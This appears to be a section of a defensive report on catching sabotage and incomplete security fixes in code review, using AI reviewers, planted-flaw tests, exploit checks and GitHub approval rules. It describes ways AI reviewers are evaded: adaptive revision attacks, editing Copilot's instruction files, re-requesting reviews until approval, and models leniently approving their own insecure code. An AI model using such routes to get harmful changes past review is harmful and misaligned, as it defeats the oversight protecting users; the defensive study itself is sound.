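One remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and the other eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis.

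| | AI shown from the start | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Were right when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Were right when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover the findings on which experts were expected to disagree least. People who decided first resisted the AI's mistakes slightly more often, but the difference of four percentage points could easily be chance in so small a study. Deciding first took no extra time, with both groups averaging a little over three minutes per image.

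The drawback is that people who had already decided hardly ever changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements after seeing the AI's assessment, about 5% of those where they had disagreed with it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same problem in earlier research on experts. If code reviewers behave similarly, a maintainer who has approved a change won't withdraw the approval because of a later AI warning. The warning therefore needs to block the merge by itself until someone has investigated it.

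In a third arrangement, the person and the AI review the change separately, and neither sees the other's verdict until both have recorded one. An objection from either blocks the change. This should come closest to the 8% in the example, because neither one's approval can sway the other, but it doesn't help with flaws that are hard for both to spot. The person also can't use the AI's explanation to understand unfamiliar code, and may spend time on ordinary bugs that the AI has already found. Tufano and colleagues suggest a similar order, in which the person sees the automated review only after submitting their own comments.

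AI output can be hidden from reviewers without slowing them down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials at Meta in which reviewers took longer when they could see AI-written fixes, because they felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes so that reviewers had to click to open them. Meta tested suggested fixes rather than safety verdicts, but the same small interface change would work for both.

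Developers may not welcome separate human and AI reviews. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, reported in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers generally preferred to have the AI's review from the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. But 46% of the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* were often worried that relying on AI would make reviews shallower. A reasonable compromise is to require separate reviews only for code where a mistake would do the most harm, such as the limits on openpilot's steering or the part of a scanner that decides whether a file is clean.

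The combination that takes the least work is to have the AI review every change and a person review only some. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes that a named person decide which changes need a human reviewer. This is risky if that person goes by the AI's verdict, because a harmful change that the AI approves would never reach a human reviewer, and the combined miss rate would be the AI's own 20%. The person should instead choose based on what the code does.

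### Helsing's two layers

Helsing's *AI-assisted vetting of software packages* describes a system in which a person sees only what two AI models have flagged. Helsing, a European defence company, uses it to check packages, which are pieces of outside developers' software that its engineers want to build on. Its security staff can't read them all because there are thousands, with regular updates.

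First, a small, fast model trained on malware examples scans each package. If it finds something suspicious, a large language model examines the files. If that model also classifies the package as malicious, a security engineer makes the final decision, helped by an AI agent that checks the package's popularity, maintenance and background. Helsing says the system has greatly reduced review times and found packages that sent data to outside servers, downloaded further code or had suspicious names.

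Requiring both models to agree reduces false alarms, but a malicious package won't reach the engineer if either model misses it. If each model caught 90% of malicious packages and their errors were independent, only 81% would reach the engineer. Helsing tries to limit these misses by tuning the models to flag too much, and the engineer handles the resulting false alarms. Helsing publishes no detection rates, so it isn't clear how well this compromise works.

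The small first model probably limits what the whole system can find. If it clears a package whose flaw doesn't look like malware, the large model never checks that package, even though it might have detected the flaw.

Helsing is considering training the small model on the later decisions. Those decisions would include the model's false alarms but none of its misses, because nobody examines the packages it passes. Sending a random sample of passed packages to the large model and the engineer would add misses to the training data and help Helsing estimate how many there are. Malicious packages are so rare, though, that the sample would have to be large or include some planted ones.

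### Cloudflare's 48,000 changes

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) gives figures for a much larger system. At Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, an AI reviewer examines a change as soon as an engineer submits it. Up to seven specialised models check areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating model then removes duplicate and weak findings and decides whether to approve the change.

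Cloudflare's system reviewed 48,095 changes between 10 March and 9 April 2026. The typical review took under four minutes, and the average cost was $1.19. Cloudflare deliberately set the system to favour approval, so a single warning doesn't block a change. A critical finding does, unless a human reviewer overrides it by writing "break glass", which happened 288 times, for 0.6% of changes.

That number suggests that the reviewer rarely gets in the way, but it is weak evidence of how well the reviewer detects problems, because a reviewer that approved everything would never need overriding. Cloudflare says that the system finds real bugs with impressive accuracy, but doesn't publish how many of its findings were correct or how many harmful changes it missed. If one change in 10,000 were sabotage, there would have been about five sabotaged changes that month. The security model alone reported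 484 critical problems, so even if it caught all five, someone would still have had to pick them out from hundreds of other reports.

Some of the rules that keep the system fast and quiet could let sabotage through. A change of ten lines or fewer usually gets the lightest review, from one general reviewer and a coordinator running on a cheaper model, with no security specialist. Almost a fifth of reviews were like this. Cloudflare makes an exception if a file's name or location suggests security, but the nine-line change to the hypothetical scanner might well be in a file named after unpacking, which might not trigger the exception. For safety tooling, a list of critical files kept by people who know the code would be a better guide than a change's size or file name.

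Cloudflare also filters out some files before the AI review, including copies of outside libraries and lists of the exact version of each outside package a program uses. This removes a lot of text that no reviewer could usefully read, but an attacker could use those files to bring in malicious code, so another check has to cover them.

The system also treats a finding as resolved if a developer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged". Cloudflare doesn't say whether this applies to critical security findings or whether the developer can be the author of the change. If both are true, a saboteur could close the warning that exposed the attack. A team can avoid this by letting only someone other than the author close a security finding, and by recording the reason.

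Cloudflare doesn't regard the system as a replacement for human review. It says the AI reviewers struggle to judge how a change affects other systems and often don't know why engineers designed something a particular way. But its human reviewers have more to read than before. In a related post, Cloudflare reports that the average number of changes submitted each week rose from about 5,600 to over 8,700 as its engineers adopted AI tools.

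An AI reviewer may add to reviewers' workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) estimates that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, pull requests from people rose by about 8% and those from bots by about 5%. A team that plans to use the time it saves to read critical code more closely may lose some of that time to the extra submissions.

### Testing a team's own process

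Published detection rates come from other people's code, reviewers and instructions, so a team needs to measure its own. Counting reviews isn't enough, because a record with many reviews can contain very little human judgement. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) that most AI-written pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. When people took part, they were often giving instructions to an agent rather than assessing the code.

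The number of human comments per thousand changed lines is a slightly better sign. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* tracked it in open-source AI projects and found that it fell for both human-written and AI-written changes. A sharp fall should worry a team, but good code also attracts fewer comments. The team has to submit harmful changes itself, as a test, to learn how many get through.

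Published benchmarks such as SEVRA-BENCH and MalPR-Bench are a convenient source of test flaws. But models may have seen some of the flaws in training, and a team's own reviewers won't know the code, so the results could overstate or understate how well review works. Adding some flaws in the team's own software would help, for instance by undoing old security fixes in a private copy.

The test also needs harmless changes. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites work by Chelate and Heuer in which AI reviewers found nearly all the flaws planted in statistical scripts but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. It also cites a study by Baumgärtner and Gurevych in which the best models found only 46.7% of real mismatches between scientific papers and their code. The tasks differed, but the gap is a reason to suspect that planted flaws can be easier to find than natural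 ones.

MalPR-Bench pairs many of its harmful changes with a harmless version that contains the complete fix and is otherwise as similar as possible. A reviewer that rejects both versions is probably reacting to the code's sensitive subject rather than the flaw. A team can make such pairs from its own past fixes, and can add ordinary merged changes to see how often the reviewer objects to routine work.

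Before the test, somebody should write down what a reviewer must say to get credit for each flaw, as Chen and colleagues did for MalPR-Bench. If they later change these criteria, they regrade every affected review. They mark each review on its verdict, its diagnosis, and whether it supports the diagnosis with the right evidence from the code. On the 31 pull requests that both reviewed, CodeRabbit earned all three marks 16 times and PRGuard 19 times.

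Scoring detection and blocking separately also reveals the opposite failure, where a reviewer finds the flaw but doesn't block the change. On 37 pull requests that removed a protection, PRGuard running on DeepSeek named every vulnerability but blocked only 33 of the requests. A maintainer who read the reviews of the other four would have known what was wrong, but an automatic rule based only on the verdict would have merged them.

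Graders shouldn't know which reviewer wrote each review. Chen and colleagues had two language models do the first grading without this information, then people settled the models' disagreements and checked some of the other grades. On a small team, the grader could be a colleague who didn't choose the test cases.

Maintainers and reviewers need to agree beforehand to be tested, as the uproar over the University of Minnesota's patches to Linux showed. They can agree that test changes will arrive during the next six months without knowing which ones they are. One person who isn't reviewing should keep a list of the test changes and make sure none reaches a release. The team should also promise not to use the results to judge individuals, or reviewers will have a reason to reject every change while the test lasts. Reviewers who know about a test will probably still be more alert than usual,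 so the measured miss rate is likely to be too low.

A team can test whether its reviewers rely too much on the AI with far fewer reviews if it uses only harmful changes that the AI wrongly approved. With a sample of all harmful changes, it would need something like 200 under each arrangement to tell an 8% combined miss rate from an 18% one. But those rates differ only because people miss 40% of the wrongly approved changes in one case and 90% in the other. The team can run the AI on 150 harmful changes, which costs little, and keep the 30 or so that it approves. Half of the reviews would show the AI's approval and half would hide it. A difference as large as 40% versus 90% would usually show up with about 15 changes in each group.

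A small test is weak evidence that a review process rarely fails. Suppose a team submits 30 harmful changes and its reviewers catch all of them. If the true miss rate were 10%, the reviewers would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time, so the team can't safely claim a miss rate much below 10%. The table gives the miss rate at which a perfect result would still occur about 5% of the time.

| Harmful changes, all caught | Miss rate still possible |
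|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The same calculation applies to false alarms. CodeRabbit raised none on the six harmless pull requests that Chen and colleagues gave it, which is compatible with an actual false alarm rate as high as 39%. A larger sample is easy to collect because a project can use several hundred harmless changes from its own history.

Repeating a test on the same flaw adds less information than it seems to. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model checked 24 medical prediction models for planted flaws, three times each. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always gave the same result, so the researchers counted only 24 independent cases and put the true rate between 80% and 99%. Similarly, thirty test changes made from ten flaws,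 with three descriptions each, could provide little more information than ten changes.

The result also applies only to the reviewer the team tested. Cloudflare's system switches to an older model when its preferred one is overloaded, so a team with a similar setup should test the older model too.

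## Checking that a safety fix removes the fault

A fix can block the reported attack without removing the fault. A review process that works well for ordinary changes may miss this, because the code is somewhat safer and the tests pass. Fixes also tend to arrive in circumstances that encourage quick approval.

Time pressure gives maintainers with a backlog of reported vulnerabilities a strong reason to merge any fix that appears to work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company and about 50 partners used the Claude Mythos Preview model to find vulnerabilities in widely used software. Serious ones took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects, which had fixed 629 of them. Maintainers also face disclosure deadlines. By convention,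 the finder of a vulnerability publishes it 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy aims for 30 days for the most serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest, with exceptions.

Secrecy can also make a fix harder to check. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw is before users have updated, so maintainers often prepare fixes in private. Some never publish an advisory, the public notice that describes a vulnerability. As a result, fewer people read the change, and its description may be deliberately vague.

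Fixes also tend to change the code that checks input or controls access, where reviewers of Chromium OS missed most security defects. Because a fix is presented as making the software safer, a reviewer who objects seems to be delaying protection. Attackers can exploit this. Jia Tan responded to reports of memory errors in xz with a supposed fix, and the University of Minnesota researchers put their flaws in patches for real bugs. However, the Chromium OS reviewers caught more security defects in changes labelled as bug fixes, so the label doesn't always make reviewers careless.

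### An incomplete fix in plexus-utils

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) describes a vulnerability in plexus-utils, a library that many Java build tools use. The library unpacked archives without checking that the file names inside were safe, so unpacking a malicious archive could write files outside the folder the user had chosen.

In 2016 the project added a check that refused any file whose location didn't begin with the location of the chosen folder. This stopped the reported attack. But the check compared the two locations as plain text, so if the user had chosen a folder called "reports", a file could still end up in a neighbouring folder called "reports-old". The project corrected the check in 2025, more than nine years later.

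The developers had understood the vulnerability in 2016 and changed the right part of the code, but got the boundary slightly wrong. Rerunning the reported attack could not have revealed this, because the first fix did block it. Iranmanesh and colleagues found the same mistake in other projects' official fixes.

One study collected 101 disclosed vulnerabilities and, for 40 of them, wrote at least one attack that still worked after the official fix. The projects later closed 14 of these gaps themselves, which is good evidence that those 14 mattered. Some of the others may be behaviour that the maintainers don't consider a vulnerability. The collection isn't a random sample, so it doesn't show that 40% of all official fixes are incomplete.

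### Five checks

Published methods for checking fixes overlap a good deal, and a team can combine them in this order:

1. Reproduce the fault in the unfixed software.
2. Confirm that the exploit test succeeds before the fix and fails after it.
3. Look for other routes to the same fault.
4. Run the project's existing tests.
5. Have someone other than the author state the root cause.

Reproducing the fault shows that it exists. Outside security firms examined 6,376 of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's models had reported and confirmed 6,009, so about 6% weren't real. Without this step, a project may change sensitive code unnecessarily, and a saboteur could invent a fault as an excuse for a change.

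The steps that reproduce the fault then become the exploit test. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written fixes, accepts an exploit test only if it triggers the vulnerability before the official fix and not afterwards. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a third run, in which the exploit must work again after the fix is removed. This rules out other reasons the exploit might have stopped working, such as a changed setting on the test machine. All 23 AI-written fixes in that study passed, but only 11 were for an independent project, and the paper doesn't treat the result as a measure of whether the fixes were correct in general.

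When an exploit test doesn't run, the fix can appear to have worked. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore record three outcomes: the exploit worked, the fix blocked it, or the run was inconclusive, for instance if the software didn't build. An inconclusive run doesn't count in the fix's favor. Their system also prevents whoever wrote a fix from editing the exploit tests, and a human team can do the same by having someone else keep and run them.

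In safety tooling, the exploit test often has to check for a missing warning instead of a crash. The test input could be a malicious file that a scanner wrongly reported as clean, or a dangerous answer that an AI evaluation's scorer wrongly passed.

### Looking for other routes

In P2Patch, a system that Iranmanesh and colleagues built, one AI agent writes an exploit for a vulnerability and another writes a fix that blocks it. The first agent then searches the fixed program for a different exploit of the same vulnerability. If it finds one, the fix has to block that too.

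In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a fix that had blocked the original exploit. It also got past 15 of the 41 second fixes, so these weren't much safer than the first. In four runs, it was still finding new exploits at the four-round limit. The system rejected exact repeats but didn't check whether the exploits differed in substance, so some may be minor variations.

The search improved the final fixes, but they still didn't block every attack. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the fixes against other attacks, which they had written in advance and hidden from the agents. Fixes written in a single attempt blocked an average of 78.1% of the attacks that the official fix blocks, and fixes from the full process blocked 84.7%. For attacks that the official fix doesn't block, the average rose from 42.1% to 62.5%.

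The full process cost $2.09 per vulnerability instead of $0.45 and typically took 26 minutes. Maintainers needed two weeks on average for a serious vulnerability, so time pressure is a poor reason to skip the search. A team can also use hidden attacks by withholding at least one exploit test from the author of the fix, who might otherwise write a fix that handles only the tested cases, even unintentionally.

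### What the existing tests add

A project's existing tests can show whether a fix breaks something else, but they are weak evidence that the fault is gone. Le, Shi and Xing had three Claude models fix 112 real bugs for *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026). Depending on the model, 94.6% to 97.3% of the fixes passed the existing tests. The researchers also ran the tests that each project's developers had added with the official fix. Claude Opus 4.7's fixes blocked the exploit in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' new tests in only 60.7%, so about a third of the fixes that blocked the exploit failed at least one of those tests.

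Failing that test doesn't always mean that the software is still vulnerable. One of the bugs was in the programming language PHP, where certain combinations of inputs crashed a function that lists the values between two endpoints. The official fix corrected how the function classifies its inputs, while a more defensive fix rejected mixed inputs with an error. Both stopped the crash and passed the existing tests, but the defensive fix also rejected combinations that PHP is supposed to accept, such as a decimal number with a digit written as text. This would be a serious problem in safety tooling, because people may switch off a scanner that keeps refusing good files.

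Comparison tests can reveal such side effects. They run two versions of a program on the same inputs and report any difference in behaviour. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an audit of 877 AI-written fixes for ordinary bugs, all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. Running the projects' full test suites showed that 68 were wrong. Comparison with the official fixes flagged 260, most of which had passed the full test suites. People examined 77 of the flagged fixes and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

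A difference from the official fix is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove a mistake. A team vetting a new fix has no official fix to compare it with, but can compare the software before and after the change and ask the author to explain each difference.

### Stating the root cause

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes how an expert reviews a fix. The expert works backwards from the crash report and the exploit's behaviour to the original mistake, then judges whether the fix corrects that mistake or only guards the place where the program crashed. This method is usually reliable but takes a lot of work.

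The place where a program crashes can be far from the mistake that caused the crash. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) gives an example from CodeMender, Google DeepMind's agent for fixing vulnerabilities. A crash report showed a program writing past the end of its memory, but the mistake was in how the program tracked elements while reading an XML document. A check added where the crash happened might have stopped that crash but left the mistake for another document to trigger.

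The nine-line change to the hypothetical scanner would probably pass the first four checks. The scan hangs before the change and finishes afterwards, other slow files no longer hang it, and the existing tests pass. But a reviewer who had to state the root cause would need to explain why the file takes so long to unpack, and would see that the change doesn't fix that. The next question is what happens to a file that the scanner skips.

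The reviewer should write the statement before reading the author's explanation, so that the explanation doesn't influence it. It helps to name the rule the software has to enforce, which for plexus-utils is that no file may land outside the chosen folder. A reviewer who starts from that rule is more likely to think of neighbouring folders than one who starts from the reported archive. A written statement also shows when a reviewer is blocking a bad fix for the wrong reason.

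Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, tried two checks on 33 unsafe changes that ordinary AI review had approved. Checking the root cause caught 23 of them, and running an exploit test caught 29. Neither check rejected any of the genuine fixes tested.

These checks mostly concern the old fault, so someone still has to review the fix like any other change. A saboteur could properly repair a real vulnerability and add a new one in the same diff. They could also leave the repair incomplete on purpose, which would be hard to tell from an honest mistake because honest fixes are so often incomplete.

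### How often AI-written fixes are wrong

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested AI-written fixes on a large scale. In the August 2025 final, systems built by seven teams spent about 143 hours finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted most of the vulnerabilities.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares how the systems checked their own fixes. All seven rebuilt the software and reran an exploit, and six ran the project's tests. Most tried a wider set of exploits before submitting. Three asked a language model to judge at least some of the fixes, and two briefly ran the fixed program on many varied inputs to see whether it still crashed. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers checked the submitted fixes by hand after the competition, so a fix that merely passed the tests could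 still fail.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the same vulnerabilities to two simpler tools, Claude Code and a minimal agent. Experts read the fixes that passed every automatic check and found that 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the minimal agent's were wrong. The two highest-scoring finalists had lower error rates, 16% and 21%. Two other finalists got fewer than a third of their submissions right, mainly because they sent bursts of invalid fixes for one or two challenges. None of the fixes from the team Shellphish was wrong. Its system tested each fix with varied inputs for five minutes, but Zhang and colleagues think strict filtering and the particular vulnerabilities it fixed also explain the result.

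A common error was to put a fixed limit on a loop that never ended, without correcting the cause. The thirty-second limit in the hypothetical scanner is the same kind of fix. Other fixes repaired only one of several affected places or introduced a new bug. One fix stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures.

*CodeMechanic* (2026) reports a manual review of 51 AI-written fixes that had blocked the exploit. Seventeen were equivalent to the developers' own repair, 17 stopped the reported attack but left related problems that the developers had fixed, and 17 broke something the software was meant to do. A fix in the second group can be a sensible stopgap when time is short, as long as the project records that the full repair is still to come.

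| Source and tool | Fixes that had stopped the exploit | Later check | Failed the later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code | 53 | Reading by experts | 20 (38%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, minimal agent | 57 | Reading by experts | 26 (46%) |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 | New attacks by an AI agent | 41 (41%) |
| Le and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | Developers' new tests | 33 (33%) |
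| *CodeMechanic* | 51 | Reading by researchers | 17 (33%) |

The later checks measure different things, so the table can't be used to rank the tools. But in every row, about a third to nearly half of the fixes that had stopped the exploit failed the later check.

Newer models do better, but progress is slow. In tests by Le and colleagues, 44% of the exploit-blocking fixes from Claude Sonnet 4.0 failed the developers' tests, compared with 33% of those from Opus 4.7. Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's ability. Le and colleagues saw an agent with web access look up the official fix and follow it, which isn't possible for a vulnerability that nobody has fixed yet.

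The companies that produce AI-written fixes publish much less about their errors. Popa and Flynn report that CodeMender contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in its first six months and that people reviewed every one before submission, but they don't report how many the reviewers rejected. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how Google now attaches CodeMender's fixes to reports from OSS-Fuzz, the fault-finding service whose warnings Jia Tan redirected in the xz attack. The system confirms that each fix compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests. Google's engineers also review the fixes, but only temporarily, during the beta. If their review ends, a volunteer maintainer could be the first person to read a fix.

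Anthropic's count of 629 fixed vulnerabilities includes every fix that a project has released, but doesn't show how many proved incomplete. A count of incomplete fixes would mean little this soon, because the gap in plexus-utils lasted nine years.

### When one model finds, fixes and reviews

Google Cloud sells CodeMender as a product that finds flaws, confirms them with working exploits and writes tested fixes. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* describes CodeMender's "critique" agents as automated peer reviewers of those fixes, but developers give final approval, according to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*. Many Project Glasswing partners now also use Mythos Preview to write fixes and check software before release, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

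If the same model fills every role, an early misunderstanding of the fault can affect every later step. The model may write an exploit test based on that misunderstanding, then write a fix that passes the test, then approve both in review. Each step appears to confirm the last even though they all rest on the same mistake.

Models are also lenient towards their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models and found that they rated their own code changes as more correct and less risky, which made them approve more of the insecure ones. The effect on approvals was strongest when the change appeared earlier in the same conversation. A team should at least start the review in a new conversation, which takes almost no effort.

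A second review may help more if a different model does it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another company, did no better than Opus 4.6. The study is small, and Song had no raw output from the same-model reviews, so it is only modest evidence for mixing models.

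Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues, cited by Song, studied more than 350 models and found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. A team therefore can't count a second model as an independent reviewer when estimating its reviewers' combined miss rate.

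P2Patch shows that one model can find faults in its own work if each fix is judged by running the exploit rather than by the model's opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both the fixes and the attacks on them, and it broke 41 of its own fixes. The same experiment with three other models gave success rates between 31% and 47%. But the model could only try attacks that it generated, and some of the hidden attacks still worked against the finished fixes.

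A team with one main model can let it reproduce faults, write exploit tests and search for other ways to trigger the faults, because the team can check the results by running the code. Stating the root cause depends on judgement, so a person should do it, starting from the original report and the unfixed code.

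## Controls that hold when a reviewer is wrong

Even careful reviewers will sometimes approve a sabotaged change. A project can limit the damage with controls that don't depend on anyone recognising the flaw. Some apply before a reviewer opens the change, and others apply only after users have installed it.

### Limits on who may submit

In 2026, GitHub gave maintainers several new ways to restrict outside contributions. A project can turn off pull requests altogether or accept them only from collaborators, who already have permission to change its code (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). Since June, a project can also limit how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once. *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (Moraes and Wolf, 2026) presents this as a way to manage the volume of pull requests.

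These limits save reviewers' time, but they are weak protection against sabotage. Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that they solve the problem of volume but not of trust, because attackers mostly get in through people or accounts that a project already trusts. The recorded cases largely support this. A collaborators-only rule would have kept out the AI agent in AISI's test, but the maintainer refused the agent's change anyway. The rule would not have stopped the attacks on Trivy, Todoist and 1Password, where the intruders had stolen trusted credentials. It would have blocked Jia Tan's first patches to xz along with those of every honest newcomer, unless Collin had made an exception.

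The collaborators-only rule can even increase the risk. If a project wants a newcomer's help, it has to give that person permission to change the code, which creates one more account worth stealing. A cap on open pull requests doesn't have this drawback. Since October, projects have been able to automatically exempt people whose accounts are old enough or who have had enough changes merged. Those conditions are reasonable for controlling volume, but Jia Tan would have met both, so a project shouldn't use them to decide whose changes need less review.

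Restricting who can open pull requests also turns away honest contributors. GitHub (2026) acknowledged that "walls don't build communities" and said it was considering milder rules, such as requiring a linked issue (a report of the problem) before anyone can open a pull request. The curl project, which makes a widely used file-transfer tool, keeps pull requests open to everyone. According to Chiang, nobody there needs to spend time on a change until it has passed all 200 automated jobs. A careful saboteur's change would also pass, but the maintainers would have more time to read it.

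### Protecting developers' accounts

In the recorded cases, better account protection would probably have prevented more harm than better code review. Logging in with a physical security key or a passkey stops most phishing, because neither works on a fake website. This requires only some hardware and a safe way to recover an account when somebody loses a key.

A strong login doesn't help if the attacker steals a token that works without one. For automated jobs, the better protection is a token that expires within minutes or hours and can do only one task. Such tokens would have expired long before the Trivy attackers used the credentials that the team had failed to replace. The Todoist intruder got from the first stolen credential to an administrator's in sixteen hours, so even a token that expired after a day would have lasted too long. If the intruder controlled an employee's computer,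 as the company suspected, they might also have been able to get new tokens as the old ones expired.

None of this would have stopped the xz attack, because the attacker was the account's rightful owner.

### Two approvals, from the right people

A project on GitHub can block every merge until a set number of people other than the author have approved the change. Jia Tan merged the xz backdoor alone. Under this rule, the attacker would have needed approval from Collin or an accomplice. Collin had already accepted one change that the backdoor relied on, and the attacker, who had invented the persona "Hans Jansen", could perhaps have invented a second maintainer too. The rule would have made the attack slower and riskier, but might not have stopped it.

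Requiring two approvals is hardest on projects with few maintainers. xz had only one before Jia Tan arrived. Godot, which makes an open-source game engine, attributes much of its backlog to the small number of qualified reviewers. If such a project required two approvals for every change, its reviewers would probably approve more changes without reading them. It makes more sense to require the second approval only for the files that matter most.

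GitHub has long let projects list the owners of each file. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which a named team must give a set number of approvals before anyone can merge a change to particular files. One example requires two approvals from the security team for any change to login code. An earlier announcement of the same feature (GitHub, 2025) gives an example that requires two approvals for changes to the files that control the build pipeline.

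That second example closely matches the attack on Todoist, where the intruder used one developer's account to change automated jobs in three repositories. Under that rule, the intruder would have had to persuade two more people or steal their accounts. But the rule controls only merging. If a pipeline runs an altered job as soon as somebody submits it, as one of Datadog's did, the attacker doesn't need to merge it. The project also has to keep passwords away from any job that runs unmerged code.

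A scanner's critical files would include the code that opens files, records results and writes the final report. They should also include the build pipeline, the list of outside packages, the safety tests and any instructions for AI reviewers. The list of critical files should itself be on the list, or a saboteur could start by removing a file from it. The nine-line change to the hypothetical scanner would then need approval from someone who knows how unpacking affects the report, even though the diff doesn't show the connection.

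Named owners would have helped less against Jia Tan, who would have been an obvious choice of owner. A rule made by the xz project also wouldn't have covered the setting that sent OSS-Fuzz's warnings about xz to Jia Tan, because that setting was in Google's repository.

Approval rules also fail if the author's allies can remove an objection. Main Branch, a newsletter about GitHub, reports that anyone with permission to change a repository's code could once dismiss a review that was blocking a merge. Projects can now limit this to named people. The setting takes a few minutes, so any project that relies on required reviews should use it.

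### A fresh review after every revision

Cancelling every approval when the code changes stops an author from getting a harmless version approved and then adding harmful code. None of the five recorded attacks is known to have used this method, but protecting against it takes little effort.

The main drawback of requiring new approvals after every edit is that even fixing a typo sends the change back to every reviewer. After the third round, people may approve it without looking. Showing them exactly what has changed since they last approved makes the extra reviews shorter and more useful.

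A security objection from an AI reviewer should also stay open through later revisions until someone other than the author has investigated it, because the reviewer's verdicts vary from one run to the next. Suppose the reviewer blocks a particular harmful change three times out of four, and each review is independent. A contributor who makes a trivial edit and requests another review after each rejection has a 76% chance of at least one approval in five attempts.

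Teams also have to check that the fresh review happens. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot doesn't automatically review a revised pull request unless the project has turned that on. Its earlier comments stay on the page, where a hurried maintainer could mistake them for a review of the current code.

### When Copilot's approval counts

On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that Copilot could submit approvals that count towards a repository's required number. Its reviews had been advisory until then, and Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* told users to rely on people for final sign-off. The feature is in public preview and off by default. A company can forbid it everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations and individual projects, and a project can restrict it to chosen file paths. New code cancels Copilot's approval, and someone can then request another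 review.

The effect depends on how many approvals the project already required:

| Approvals required | Copilot's approvals | People besides the author who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| One | Don't count | One |
| One | Count | None, if Copilot approves |
| Two | Don't count | Two |
| Two | Count | One, if Copilot approves |

The best argument for the feature is that many changes get no careful human review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed only 68% of pull requests by April 2026. A project with one maintainer has nobody else to ask, and an AI approval is better than none. An AI review usually takes less than 30 seconds, according to GitHub's documentation, and GitHub estimates that one at the default level costs between $0.25 and $5. If Copilot handled spelling corrections in the documentation, people could spend longer on the code that decides whether a file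 is safe.

Approval of changes to safety tooling often has to protect against a stolen account. Under a one-approval rule, an intruder who controls a developer's account still has to get a change past a colleague. If Copilot's approval counts, the intruder only has to get it past a product that anyone can buy and practise on in private. In the experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, 32 of 33 harmful changes passed AI review after another model revised the arguments for them. Todoist used its own reviewer rather than Copilot, but that reviewer also flagged no problems in the intruder's changes.

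Copilot also has blind spots that a saboteur could read about. It doesn't review the files that list a project's outside packages, although a change there can bring in a whole program that nobody has read. In November, GitHub introduced an adaptive setting that gives routine changes only a quick pass (*Copilot code review*, 2026). A nine-line change that stops a scanner from hanging could easily look routine. GitHub chooses the mix of models and customers can't change it, so a team that has measured Copilot's detection rate can't be sure how long the figure will stay valid.

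A contributor can also change the instructions Copilot uses to review their code, because Copilot reads a project's custom instructions from the submitted version. It does this so that teams can test changes to the instructions before merging them. A team should require a person's approval for any change to the instruction files, and shouldn't count Copilot's approval on a pull request that includes such a change.

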